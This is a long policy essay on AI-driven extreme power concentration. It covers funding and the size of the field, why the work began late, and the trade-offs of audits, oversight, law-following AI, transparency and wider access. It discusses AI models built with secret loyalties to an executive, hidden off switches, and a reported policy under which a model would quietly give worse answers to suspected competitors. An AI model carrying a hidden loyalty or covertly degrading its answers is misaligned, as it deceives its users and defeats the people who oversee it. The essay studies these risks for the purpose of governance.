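Research on ordinary market problems can also arrive at extreme power concentration. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts with an old puzzle in economics. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and its producers struggle to earn a living from it. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of extracting useful ideas from many documents have partly protected them, but AI removes much of that difficulty.

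Vincent and his colleagues argue that eventually only those who already have market power can profit from new information, because they can exploit it on a large scale and keep some of it private. Two such firms would be more powerful together than apart, so nothing would naturally stop them from combining. In the extreme case, which the researchers call a "capital singularity", very few actors, or even one, would hold financial, informational and market power.

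They propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers negotiate jointly with AI companies over the use of their work. A natural limit seems likely, since large firms often become clumsy and governments sometimes break them up. But their paper shows that someone can reach roughly Hadshar's conclusion from the economics of information, without invoking a coup or secret loyalty.

### Hadshar's reply

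In the 80,000 Hours interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised a version of the critics' objection with Hadshar. Qureshi said that countries already have antitrust laws and taxes on the rich, and that many people already work on inequality and misinformation, and asked why we shouldn't simply do more of that.

Hadshar answered that this work is relevant and helpful but won't produce the safeguards that matter most. Many of the dangers arise only once AI can do a large share of all valuable work, so some safeguards have to restrict the AI systems themselves. She doubts that antitrust lawyers or investigative journalists will naturally end up designing these. Keeping the current checks won't be enough, because society will need new ones for a time when someone can make a huge workforce loyal to one person.

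She thinks that nobody will build some safeguards without a special effort, and that others will be built but will be inadequate. The first group includes training AI to follow the law, auditing models for secret loyalties, and securing models against tampering by insiders. The second includes rules for how governments use AI. Officials already pay a lot of attention to individual projects, but few of them are thinking about extreme power concentration.

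She seems right that antitrust work won't produce most of these safeguards. A court could break up an AI company without learning whether its models secretly serve the chief executive, and the smaller companies might have the same problem. But she may underrate the researchers who worry about misaligned AI. They would build some of these safeguards anyway, because they need to find hidden aims whether or not a person put them there. The reading list in the 80,000 Hours profile includes the alignment paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, and the profile notes that such audits protect against both AI takeover and human power grabs.

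Antitrust could also make secret loyalties riskier to attempt, by keeping several AI companies close enough together to check one another's models.

The two main funders differ somewhat on Hadshar's point. The Future of Life Institute told applicants in 2024 that it probably wouldn't support projects that only reinforced existing ways of limiting concentration. Longview Philanthropy said in 2026 that defences did not have to be specific to AI, because many checks and balances apply generally. It also acknowledged that most of its priority areas already had active research communities, and it wanted them to take much more capable AI seriously, which is close to how the critics describe what is new.

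### Dedicated work since 2024

The first public funding for the subject came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology. Its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million, with applications reviewed in July and October 2024. The call described both governments and companies as possible culprits, and warned that "there would be no going back". Applicants could propose publicly run AI, AI assistants loyal to individual users, or new ways to share income when labour has lost its value.

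The Institute chose 13 projects, which vary widely:

- *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* will investigate how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and military systems.
- Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- Formation Research will try to forecast how likely different kinds of lock-in are.
- The Institute for Security and Technology will work with the Institute for Law & AI on when American regulators should weigh national security in antitrust cases about AI.
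- OpenMined will build a prototype that lets the owners of data keep control of it and charge AI companies for each query.

Only some of this work is about a small group gaining lasting control. The project on lobbying would fit into a programme on corporate power, and OpenMined's prototype is very close to what Vincent and his colleagues want. Another grant, for research on safeguards that people can't easily remove from freely available models, is mainly about letting power spread without making misuse easier.

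Most of the main texts then appeared within four months. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, and *The Intelligence Curse*, *AI-Enabled Coups* and the first version of the 80,000 Hours page followed in April. They gave people several arguments to disagree about. Hadshar's broader version of the page, published in December, was the first general introduction to the risk.

Organisations then began to look for recruits. Until February 2026, Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited people to ask for funding, expert advice or help setting up a project, even if they had no relevant expertise and no concrete idea of what to do. Longview Philanthropy's funding call, which closed in July 2026, listed twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties, government use of AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the economics of automation. Typical grants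 were to be $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for six to eighteen months. A separate track offered individuals support, usually for about three months, while they learned about the subject.

### How many people and how much money

The figure of a few dozen people includes those who work on power concentration as only part of their job. In 2026, a researcher in the field estimated that perhaps a dozen people worked on it full-time. The two figures are compatible, so they do not suggest that the field shrank.

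The age and size of the field both depend on whom one counts. 80,000 Hours names six organisations that have studied the problem or taken an interest in it: Forethought, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. Most of them work mainly on other things. 80,000 Hours adds that the papers on gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse came from researchers who work elsewhere. A lawyer who studies surveillance or an engineer who builds audits may do more to reduce the risk than someone who writes about it full-time, but probably wouldn't be counted.

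People in the field agree that it is small. Stead and Hobbs write that relatively few organisations work on the risk. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of Formation Research, calls research on lock-in neglected. It opens by warning that its ideas are slightly out of date, and that its author published them anyway because other work had to come first, which suggests how little time people in the field have. They would all like more colleagues or more funding, so they have some reason to stress how few they are, but no larger count contradicts them.

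The amount of funding is harder to establish. According to 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute's $4 million programme was the only public round of grants on the subject as of September 2025. The Institute expected to award between $1 million and $4 million, with individual budgets of $100,000 to $500,000, but its list of winning projects doesn't include how much each received. Thirteen grants of $100,000 would total $1.3 million, while an average of about $308,000 would bring the total to $4 million. So the true total could be less than half the $4 million that people usually quote.

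Longview Philanthropy had not named any recipients on the page for its call by late November 2026. One typical grant in each of the twelve areas would cost a total of $1.2 million to $24 million a year, so it is not yet clear whether this round will be much bigger than the first.

Private money is also available. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, up to September 2025, but it shares its report on that spending only with people considering gifts of more than $100,000. The fund covers advanced AI in general, and outsiders can't tell how much went to work on power concentration. In December 2025, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, invited people with plans in the area to apply for money to change careers.

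Even so, the public sums look small compared with those for related subjects. Coefficient Giving launched a $40 million call for technical AI safety research in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Stan reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant, nine times the maximum for the whole Future of Life Institute programme.

The study of corporate power is better funded too, though not lavishly. In November 2025, the Ford Foundation approved a one-year grant of $367,500 to the AI Now Institute (*General support for research on diagnosing the harms*). Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a much larger effort by a coalition of foundations, including several $500,000 grants for civil rights, labour and public accountability. Humanity AI (2026) then announced a $10 million call for projects in which workers, students, artists and other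 communities decide how to use or govern AI.

| Year | Subject | Funder | Public amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Keeping AI beneficial | Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project | About $7 million for 37 teams |
| 2024 | AI-driven power concentration | Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million for 13 projects |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving | $40 million |
| 2026 | Extreme power concentration | Longview Philanthropy | No total announced |
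| 2026 | Communities' power over AI | Humanity AI | $10 million |

These numbers are part of Hadshar's case for working on the problem. She told 80,000 Hours that it gets so much less attention than the risk of extinction from AI that working on it could be competitive even if it were a hundredth as important. The reasoning is that the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the thousandth. If the value of adding one person falls in proportion to the number already working on a problem, that person can do as much good on a problem that is a hundredth as important but has a hundredth as many people.

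Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full-time on AI safety. If a dozen people work on power concentration, that is about 90 times as many, which is close to Hadshar's figure. If three dozen do, it is about 30 times as many, and the $40 million call is only ten times the size of the $4 million one. A hundredth is therefore at the low end of the range. The calculation also assumes that it is equally easy to make progress on the two problems, and 80,000 Hours says it is too early to tell how tractable power concentration is.

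### Why the work started so late

The most common explanation is that researchers took up misaligned AI first. The Future of Life Institute's history supports this. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced about $7 million for research to keep AI beneficial, nine years before the Institute's call on power concentration. Some of the winning projects, chosen from almost 300 applications, were about law, policy and economics, so the programme wasn't only about misalignment, but it didn't focus on people using AI to concentrate power.

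People had already thought of them. Max Tegmark, who made that announcement, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story in which a secretive team inside a company uses AI to get rich, build a media empire and finally take over the world. The order of work makes some sense, though, because nobody can use a powerful AI system to rule unless they can make it do what they want. Who gives the instructions became a more pressing question as AI models got better at following them.

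The subject probably also got little attention because the risk depends on AI that can replace most human labour, which many experts thought was very far off. In the 2022 edition of the large survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later that date had moved to 2047, and the equivalent date for automating every occupation had moved from 2164 to 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the gap between the two forecasts shows how much the answers depend on the wording. But both dates moved closer shortly before the first call for proposals, and Longview Philanthropy now thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards concentrated power could plausibly occur within five years.

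Very advanced AI seemed far off, but that can't fully explain why so few people studied AI-enabled power concentration. An AI takeover also requires very advanced AI, and people were already paying for research on that risk in 2015. One difference may be that researchers could study misalignment in the abstract. To study a seizure of power, it helps to know which companies are ahead, how armies buy AI and what the models are like, and nobody knew these things in 2015.

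Political sensitivity is a better explanation for why the field is still small than for why it began late. 80,000 Hours lists several ways the work could backfire. It could provoke opposition from people who stand to gain from concentrated power, or give them ideas. It could also start a scramble in which everyone tries to seize power first because they believe everyone else is about to.

Hadshar therefore advises researchers to keep public work abstract and to consider what a particular reader already knows. She is not a technical expert, so she thinks she is unlikely to give the head of an AI company a clever technical idea. She is more careful about what she might tell a head of state in a country with little AI, because she might notice something that person had missed. She thinks the subject suits only certain temperaments, since some researchers need to be free to publish whatever they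 think is true.

There is good evidence that people in the field take these dangers seriously. Longview Philanthropy refused partisan proposals and asked applicants how others might misuse their results. There is much less evidence that fear of misuse kept anyone away before 2024. Biosecurity researchers face the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form, and built a field anyway. Some work may also have been kept secret, in which case the field is a little older and larger than the public record suggests.

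The relevant knowledge is also scattered across fields, which may help explain why so few people work on the subject. Longview Philanthropy says the problem "sprawls across disciplines", and the people it hoped would apply for career funding included legal scholars, former military officers, economists, investigative journalists and AI engineers. Most of the political science used in the 2025 paper on coups was already available, including Singh's 2014 book on coups, but few people who had read it were also thinking about whether someone could hide a loyalty in an AI model. Scattered knowledge plausibly slowed the field's growth, although many established fields, such as climate policy, also draw on several disciplines. It explains the slow growth better than it explains why the field began so recently. It also makes the field look smaller than it is, since a specialist in surveillance law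 may never describe their work as research on extreme power concentration.

Some people may have stayed away because they thought the problem would solve itself, and others because they thought it was hopeless. Hadshar has heard both objections and suggests, partly as a joke, that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle. That doesn't really follow, because the two groups may be imagining different futures. If AI progress is gradual and several companies stay level, existing institutions may well cope. If one company gets an enormous lead within months, there might be very little anyone else could do. Both objections could be right about those cases without showing that work on the cases in between is pointless. Nobody has counted how many people stayed away for either reason.

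People who think the problem will solve itself usually expect powerful people to protect their own position. When Qureshi asked why they wouldn't, Hadshar replied that they already neglect other dangers to themselves. A war, mass unemployment or a dispute about the rights of AI systems could take up all their attention. They might also struggle to tell ordinary collusion between business leaders from the kind that would permanently take away their power. Some might not mind losing it. If returns on capital became enormous, anyone who owned shares could become very rich, and Hadshar worries that many would give up their political rights in exchange.

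The field's small size also makes it harder to join. 80,000 Hours says there are hardly any jobs directly on the problem. It advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it, because badly planned efforts could do harm and there are not yet any projects to which it would confidently send lots of people. This advice seems sensible for individual readers, but it comes from the main introduction to the subject, and the projects are missing partly because so few people have had time to develop them. Longview Philanthropy is trying to address this with career funding, but three months is a short time for an expert on coups to learn how to audit an AI model.

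## What the disagreement changes in practice, and how it could be narrowed

So few people work on extreme power concentration that they can't pursue every safeguard, and their beliefs about its causes affect which ones they choose. The options include audits for secret loyalties, government oversight of AI companies, AI that follows the law, transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and wider access to the strongest models. None of these restrains every actor, and each could give some actor more power.

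| Measure | Whom it mainly restrains | Whom it could strengthen | What it leaves mostly untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Company heads, spies and other insiders | A head of state, and whoever runs the audits | Open loyalty to a leader, and economic dependence on AI |
| Government oversight of AI companies | Company heads | Officials, especially the head of state | A government's abuse of its own AI |
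| AI that follows the law | Anyone who needs AI to break the law | Whoever writes or interprets the law | Legal routes to power, such as growing very rich |
| Transparency | Anyone who relies on secrecy | Rivals and thieves | A loss of leverage that everybody can see |
| Wider access | Anyone who would otherwise have exclusive access | Terrorists, and firms with the most compute | Secret loyalties, and the falling value of labour |

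### Audits that weaken a check on government

Suppose a company supplies most of an army's AI, and its chief executive has built a secret loyalty into the models. An audit might find it before the army deploys them. But in her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described a more awkward case, in which a well-meaning company might hide an off switch in its models to use if the government tries to seize power with them. An audit good enough to find the secret loyalty would probably find the off switch too, and the company would lose a way of stopping the government.

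The overall effect of audits is hard to judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company head and a head of state each have a 6% chance of seizing power, and only one of them can succeed, so the total risk is 12%. If audits cut the company head's chance to 2% and raise the head of state's to 8%, the total falls to 10%. If they raise the head of state's chance to 11% instead, the total rises to 13%. Two people could therefore agree on how well audits find secret loyalties and still disagree about whether to require them, because they disagree about how much audits would help the head of state.

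A company could avoid the problem by publishing a rule that its military models will not help anyone cancel an election, and letting auditors check that the models follow it. But a government can demand the removal of any limit it knows about, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's. A hidden switch might survive that demand, but outsiders would have to trust the company's intentions, and the next chief executive would inherit it.

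Davidson is wary of secret safeguards for a similar reason. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast episode about AI-enabled coups, the host asked him about employees who might quietly add a ban on coups to a model. Davidson said this was too similar to installing a secret loyalty and should be taboo. As a check that everyone could know about, he suggested that an army could buy AI from two companies that train their models separately and have each company's AI audit the other's. One company's system might control a robot while the other's could shut it down.

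That seems better than a hidden switch, but it requires two companies with similar abilities and a government willing to accept the arrangement. A president who planned to stay in power illegally would have good reason to refuse. The side effects of audits are therefore most worrying where courts and legislatures are already weak.

It also matters who does the auditing. Longview Philanthropy invited work on methods such as checking a model's digital fingerprint against an independent registry, but it warned that a state could misuse these methods to control how companies train their models.

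None of this matters much to someone who mainly fears the intelligence curse, because a government can become dependent on a company even if the company's models are honest.

### Government oversight of AI companies

Davidson told AXRP that very little constrains AI companies now, and that their chief executives face few effective checks. He thinks even a single national AI project could reduce the risk of a coup if its designers took great care, but he would prefer several competing projects under regulation.

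Oversight looks riskier to someone who fears a head of state, because the officials who learn what the companies can do, and who can order changes, may answer to that leader. If the intelligence curse argument is right, oversight might also weaken when people need it most.

One response is to spread oversight among several institutions. Hadshar wants legislators and judges to have excellent AI systems, so they can keep up with the executive branch. She compared the problem to writing the US Constitution. Each new check seems to need another check on it, but at some point people have to decide the system is balanced.

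Hadshar and MacAskill also favour a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI but contract the work out to several companies. This would keep some competition inside the project, though Hadshar accepts that it would fail if a massive intelligence explosion left one company far ahead. She also worries about whether people could design such an important institution well from scratch.

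### AI that follows the law

A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and more than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in Cambridge that August. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it might be particularly important for AI that works for governments.

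They argue that punishment is already a weak restraint on officials, who may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon. But human officials may still fear prison or disgrace, and they have consciences. An AI system that simply did what its user wanted would have none of these reasons to refuse. Few people at the workshop disputed that legal liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

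*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) compares law-following AI systems to company officers, whose duty to obey the law overrides their other duties. Such systems should appeal to anyone who fears an illegal seizure of power, whoever might attempt it. They would be especially useful against a head of state, because a law-following army would not obey an illegal order to cancel an election.

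But an army that always followed the law would strengthen whoever decides what the law is. Longview Philanthropy asks what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down. Davidson suggested that the model could predict how the US Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition matters because the judges might support a coup, and a model that relied on a prediction of their actual ruling would then support the coup too.

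Breaking the law can also do good. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States exists because part of the British state broke away illegally. Davidson said he hadn't thought much about how often lawbreaking had led to good results. He imagined California declaring independence illegally but with broad support across the country. An automated army would have to respond somehow, so the people who trained it would have partly decided the outcome in advance, perhaps without realising it.

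*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI could make civil disobedience against unjust laws impossible, and that AI companies might direct their systems to enforce some laws and ignore others for commercial reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The objection to perfect enforcement seems weaker against a narrow rule for government AI, since a system can refuse to break the law without forcing everyone else to obey it.

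The measure might also fail for technical reasons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI. Even if they could, compliance would do little to block the economic routes to concentrated power, which can be legal.

### Transparency and wider access

Hadshar favours transparency about AI use because it could help against every route to extreme power concentration. If a company suddenly began using its best AI far more internally, this could be a sign of a plot to seize power, a growing economic lead or a campaign to influence voters.

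But information alone isn't enough to prevent power concentration. If the intelligence curse took hold, people might know how dependent their government was on AI companies and still be unable to apply pressure by withholding their labour, because it would no longer be needed. Disclosure could also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that it may be hard to share information about AI capabilities without leaking sensitive details, and a country that learned it was behind might take more risks to catch up.

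Wider access is more divisive. Konwinski, a computer scientist who helped found the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies are deciding who can work on the most advanced AI. One of his examples is an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers if a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it was entitled to make that decision.

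He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent scientists large amounts of compute and access to the best models. He cites the internet as a precedent, since its designers kept its basic protocols open. He concedes that the commons' budget would not match those of the largest AI companies.

Wider access to advanced AI models would help most against exclusive access, and much less against economic concentration. The Future of Life Institute points out that the leading technology companies became extremely powerful even though most of their core products had open-source alternatives. Access to an excellent model wouldn't restore the bargaining power of someone whose labour nobody needed. If the model had a secret loyalty, giving it to more people would spread that loyalty.

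Someone who fears terrorism more than dictatorship might oppose wider access altogether. As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't. This doesn't specify what counts as safe, so people who accept the compromise could still disagree about almost every model.

### Whether agreeing on measures is enough

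Some measures have supporters in several camps. Transparency, whistleblower protection and AI tools for checking facts could help against both plots to seize power and gradual shifts in who holds it. Davidson also thinks that most measures against coups would help against misaligned AI, and that the main exception is the choice between one AI project and several. Perhaps researchers should pursue the measures they agree on without first resolving their disagreement.

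That would work up to a point, but their disagreements would come back once somebody had to write a law. Sending reports on AI use to the government would make sense if the main danger was a company head, but if it was a head of state, it would be safer to send them to courts, legislators and journalists as well. Figures on revenue and market share would matter more for the economic routes, and the instructions companies give their public chatbots would matter more for epistemic interference. Collecting everything would be expensive and intrusive, so legislators would have to choose which information to require.

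People would also have to decide what to fund first. Hadshar said that if she had to pick one area, she would choose work on public understanding, because it helps against the other routes and against other problems from AI. This work could backfire, since a tool that helps citizens coordinate might also help plotters. Someone who thought a coup was by far the most likely route could reasonably fund audits instead.

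So researchers who agree on measures may still need a shared framework, but Hadshar argues against settling on one too soon. She thinks it is unclear which frameworks will be most useful, and that different people will find different ones easier to work with. She wants to consider both deliberate plots and structural forces, because she expects both to matter. Longview Philanthropy is also cautious, and expects its current understanding to prove "incomplete and partly wrong".

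Stead and Hobbs argue that a common framework would give people a shared language and help them assess how likely and severe different risks are and decide where to intervene.

These two positions are more compatible than they appear. Doctors can agree on what counts as a heart attack while disagreeing about what causes most of them. But a definition may assume a theory of causes. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires an actor whose power disempowers most people. If funders adopted it as a strict test, they might reject research on gradual disempowerment, which may involve no such actor, before anyone had shown that it was unimportant. For now, it seems best to agree on words for the outcome and leave the causes open.

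### How to tell agreement from two opposed camps

Surveys could show where people agree, but an average can hide a split. Suppose ten researchers rate how much government oversight of AI companies would reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). Here are two invented sets of answers:

| | Ratings | Average | Median | Within one point of the median | Exactly on the median |
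| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Group B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Delphi study's rule for consensus requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. By that rule, Group A has reached consensus and Group B has not. Nobody in Group B gave the average answer. Perhaps half of them fear a company head, whom oversight would restrain, and the other half fear a head of state, whom oversight might help.

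Two narrower questions could test this. How much would oversight help if a company head were trying to seize power? How much would it help if a head of state were? If nearly everyone in Group B answered 5 to the first question and 1 to the second, they would agree about what oversight does, and their apparent disagreement about how to respond would only be about who is dangerous.

The rule can also overstate agreement. Ten people might all give transparency a 4 while each imagining a different law, so a survey should describe each measure in some detail and ask people to explain their answers.

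### Testing definitions on the same cases

People who use different definitions could make progress with little effort by considering the same short cases, such as the ten-year ruler. They might agree on a common definition, or at least find out which words they disagree about.

Researchers have started to narrow the disagreement. Hadshar gave feedback on earlier drafts of Stead and Hobbs's text, so two of the main definitions did not develop in isolation. But people still describe the outcome differently. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of states that don't answer to their citizens and are more stable and totalitarian than any before. The example of the head of state with the loyal army might fit that description, but it does not fit Hadshar's definition.

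Researchers could also ask how bad each case would be. This would separate disagreements about harm from disagreements about the definition, which is useful because more evidence about AI can't settle whether people with comfortable lives also need a say.

### Comparing the routes and forecasting them

Agreement about causes will probably be harder to reach. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar calls for more analysis of how important each route is and how the routes interact. The interactions matter because two people can agree on the overall estimate and still have good reasons to choose different measures.

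Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a power grab at 10%. The first thinks there is a one in three chance that most people will no longer be able to tell what is going on, and that the chance of a power grab is 20% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't, which averages to 10% (1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × 5%). The second thinks the chance is 10% either way. The first would expect a measure that completely prevented the confusion to halve the risk, while the second would expect it to make no difference.

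The Future of Life Institute is funding some of this work, including a review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance that will also map the most likely scenarios for concentrated power. Longview Philanthropy invited proposals to compare different measures. Hadshar suggests the answers may depend on the speed of AI progress. She thinks epistemic interference may matter more if progress is slow, because it takes time to turn influence over people's beliefs into power. Researchers could therefore compare the routes separately for fast and slow progress.

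Forecasts would make these comparisons easier to check, but Longview Philanthropy admits that it lacks detailed ones. Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an AI-enabled coup was roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their heads would want more influence. He was less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as installing a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. If these two less certain steps each have a 40% chance, their combined chance is 16%, and the overall risk is 10% if the likelier steps have a combined chance of about 63%.

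As he explained this, Davidson began to wonder whether the figure should be higher, because a head of state might seize power instead. That is a good reason to write down the steps behind an estimate, so that other people can see which routes it covers and say which step they disagree with.

The most useful forecasts would be about early steps toward concentrated power and would state their conditions. For example, if one company's best model is at least a year ahead of all its rivals at the end of 2028, how likely is it that the company will supply most of its government's military AI two years later? People who disagree about coups could answer this and learn who was closer, without waiting for a coup. Dozens of such results might show whose views are more accurate, though a single one wouldn't prove much.

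The Future of Life Institute's grant to Formation Research covers the forecasting model and a benchmark for measuring how much particular AI systems add to the risk of lock-in. On its grant page, the Institute describes both as future work.

### Indicators

Indicators could show whether any of these routes is becoming more likely. The Future of Life Institute is also funding a risk index that tracks how AI enables power concentration under all types of government, including mature democracies. The project will document AI's role when countries become more autocratic. This could help people agree about causes by showing which changes tend to come first. It could also help them agree on a response if they decided in advance what level of the index would justify action. As with the forecasting model, the Institute's page describes a plan rather than results.

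A single score, like an average rating, would hide important differences. One country might have a single commander for all its autonomous weapons but widely shared wealth, while another has a well-supervised army but one dominant AI company. The two could get the same score even though they need very different responses. An index that reported military, economic, political and epistemic changes separately would be much more useful to people who disagree about the routes to power concentration.

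The most important changes may also be secret. Longview Philanthropy wants researchers to monitor agreements between governments and AI companies, how officials use AI, and changes in the companies' internal policies. An index based only on public information could miss many of these, so researchers would need whistleblowers or access to internal records.
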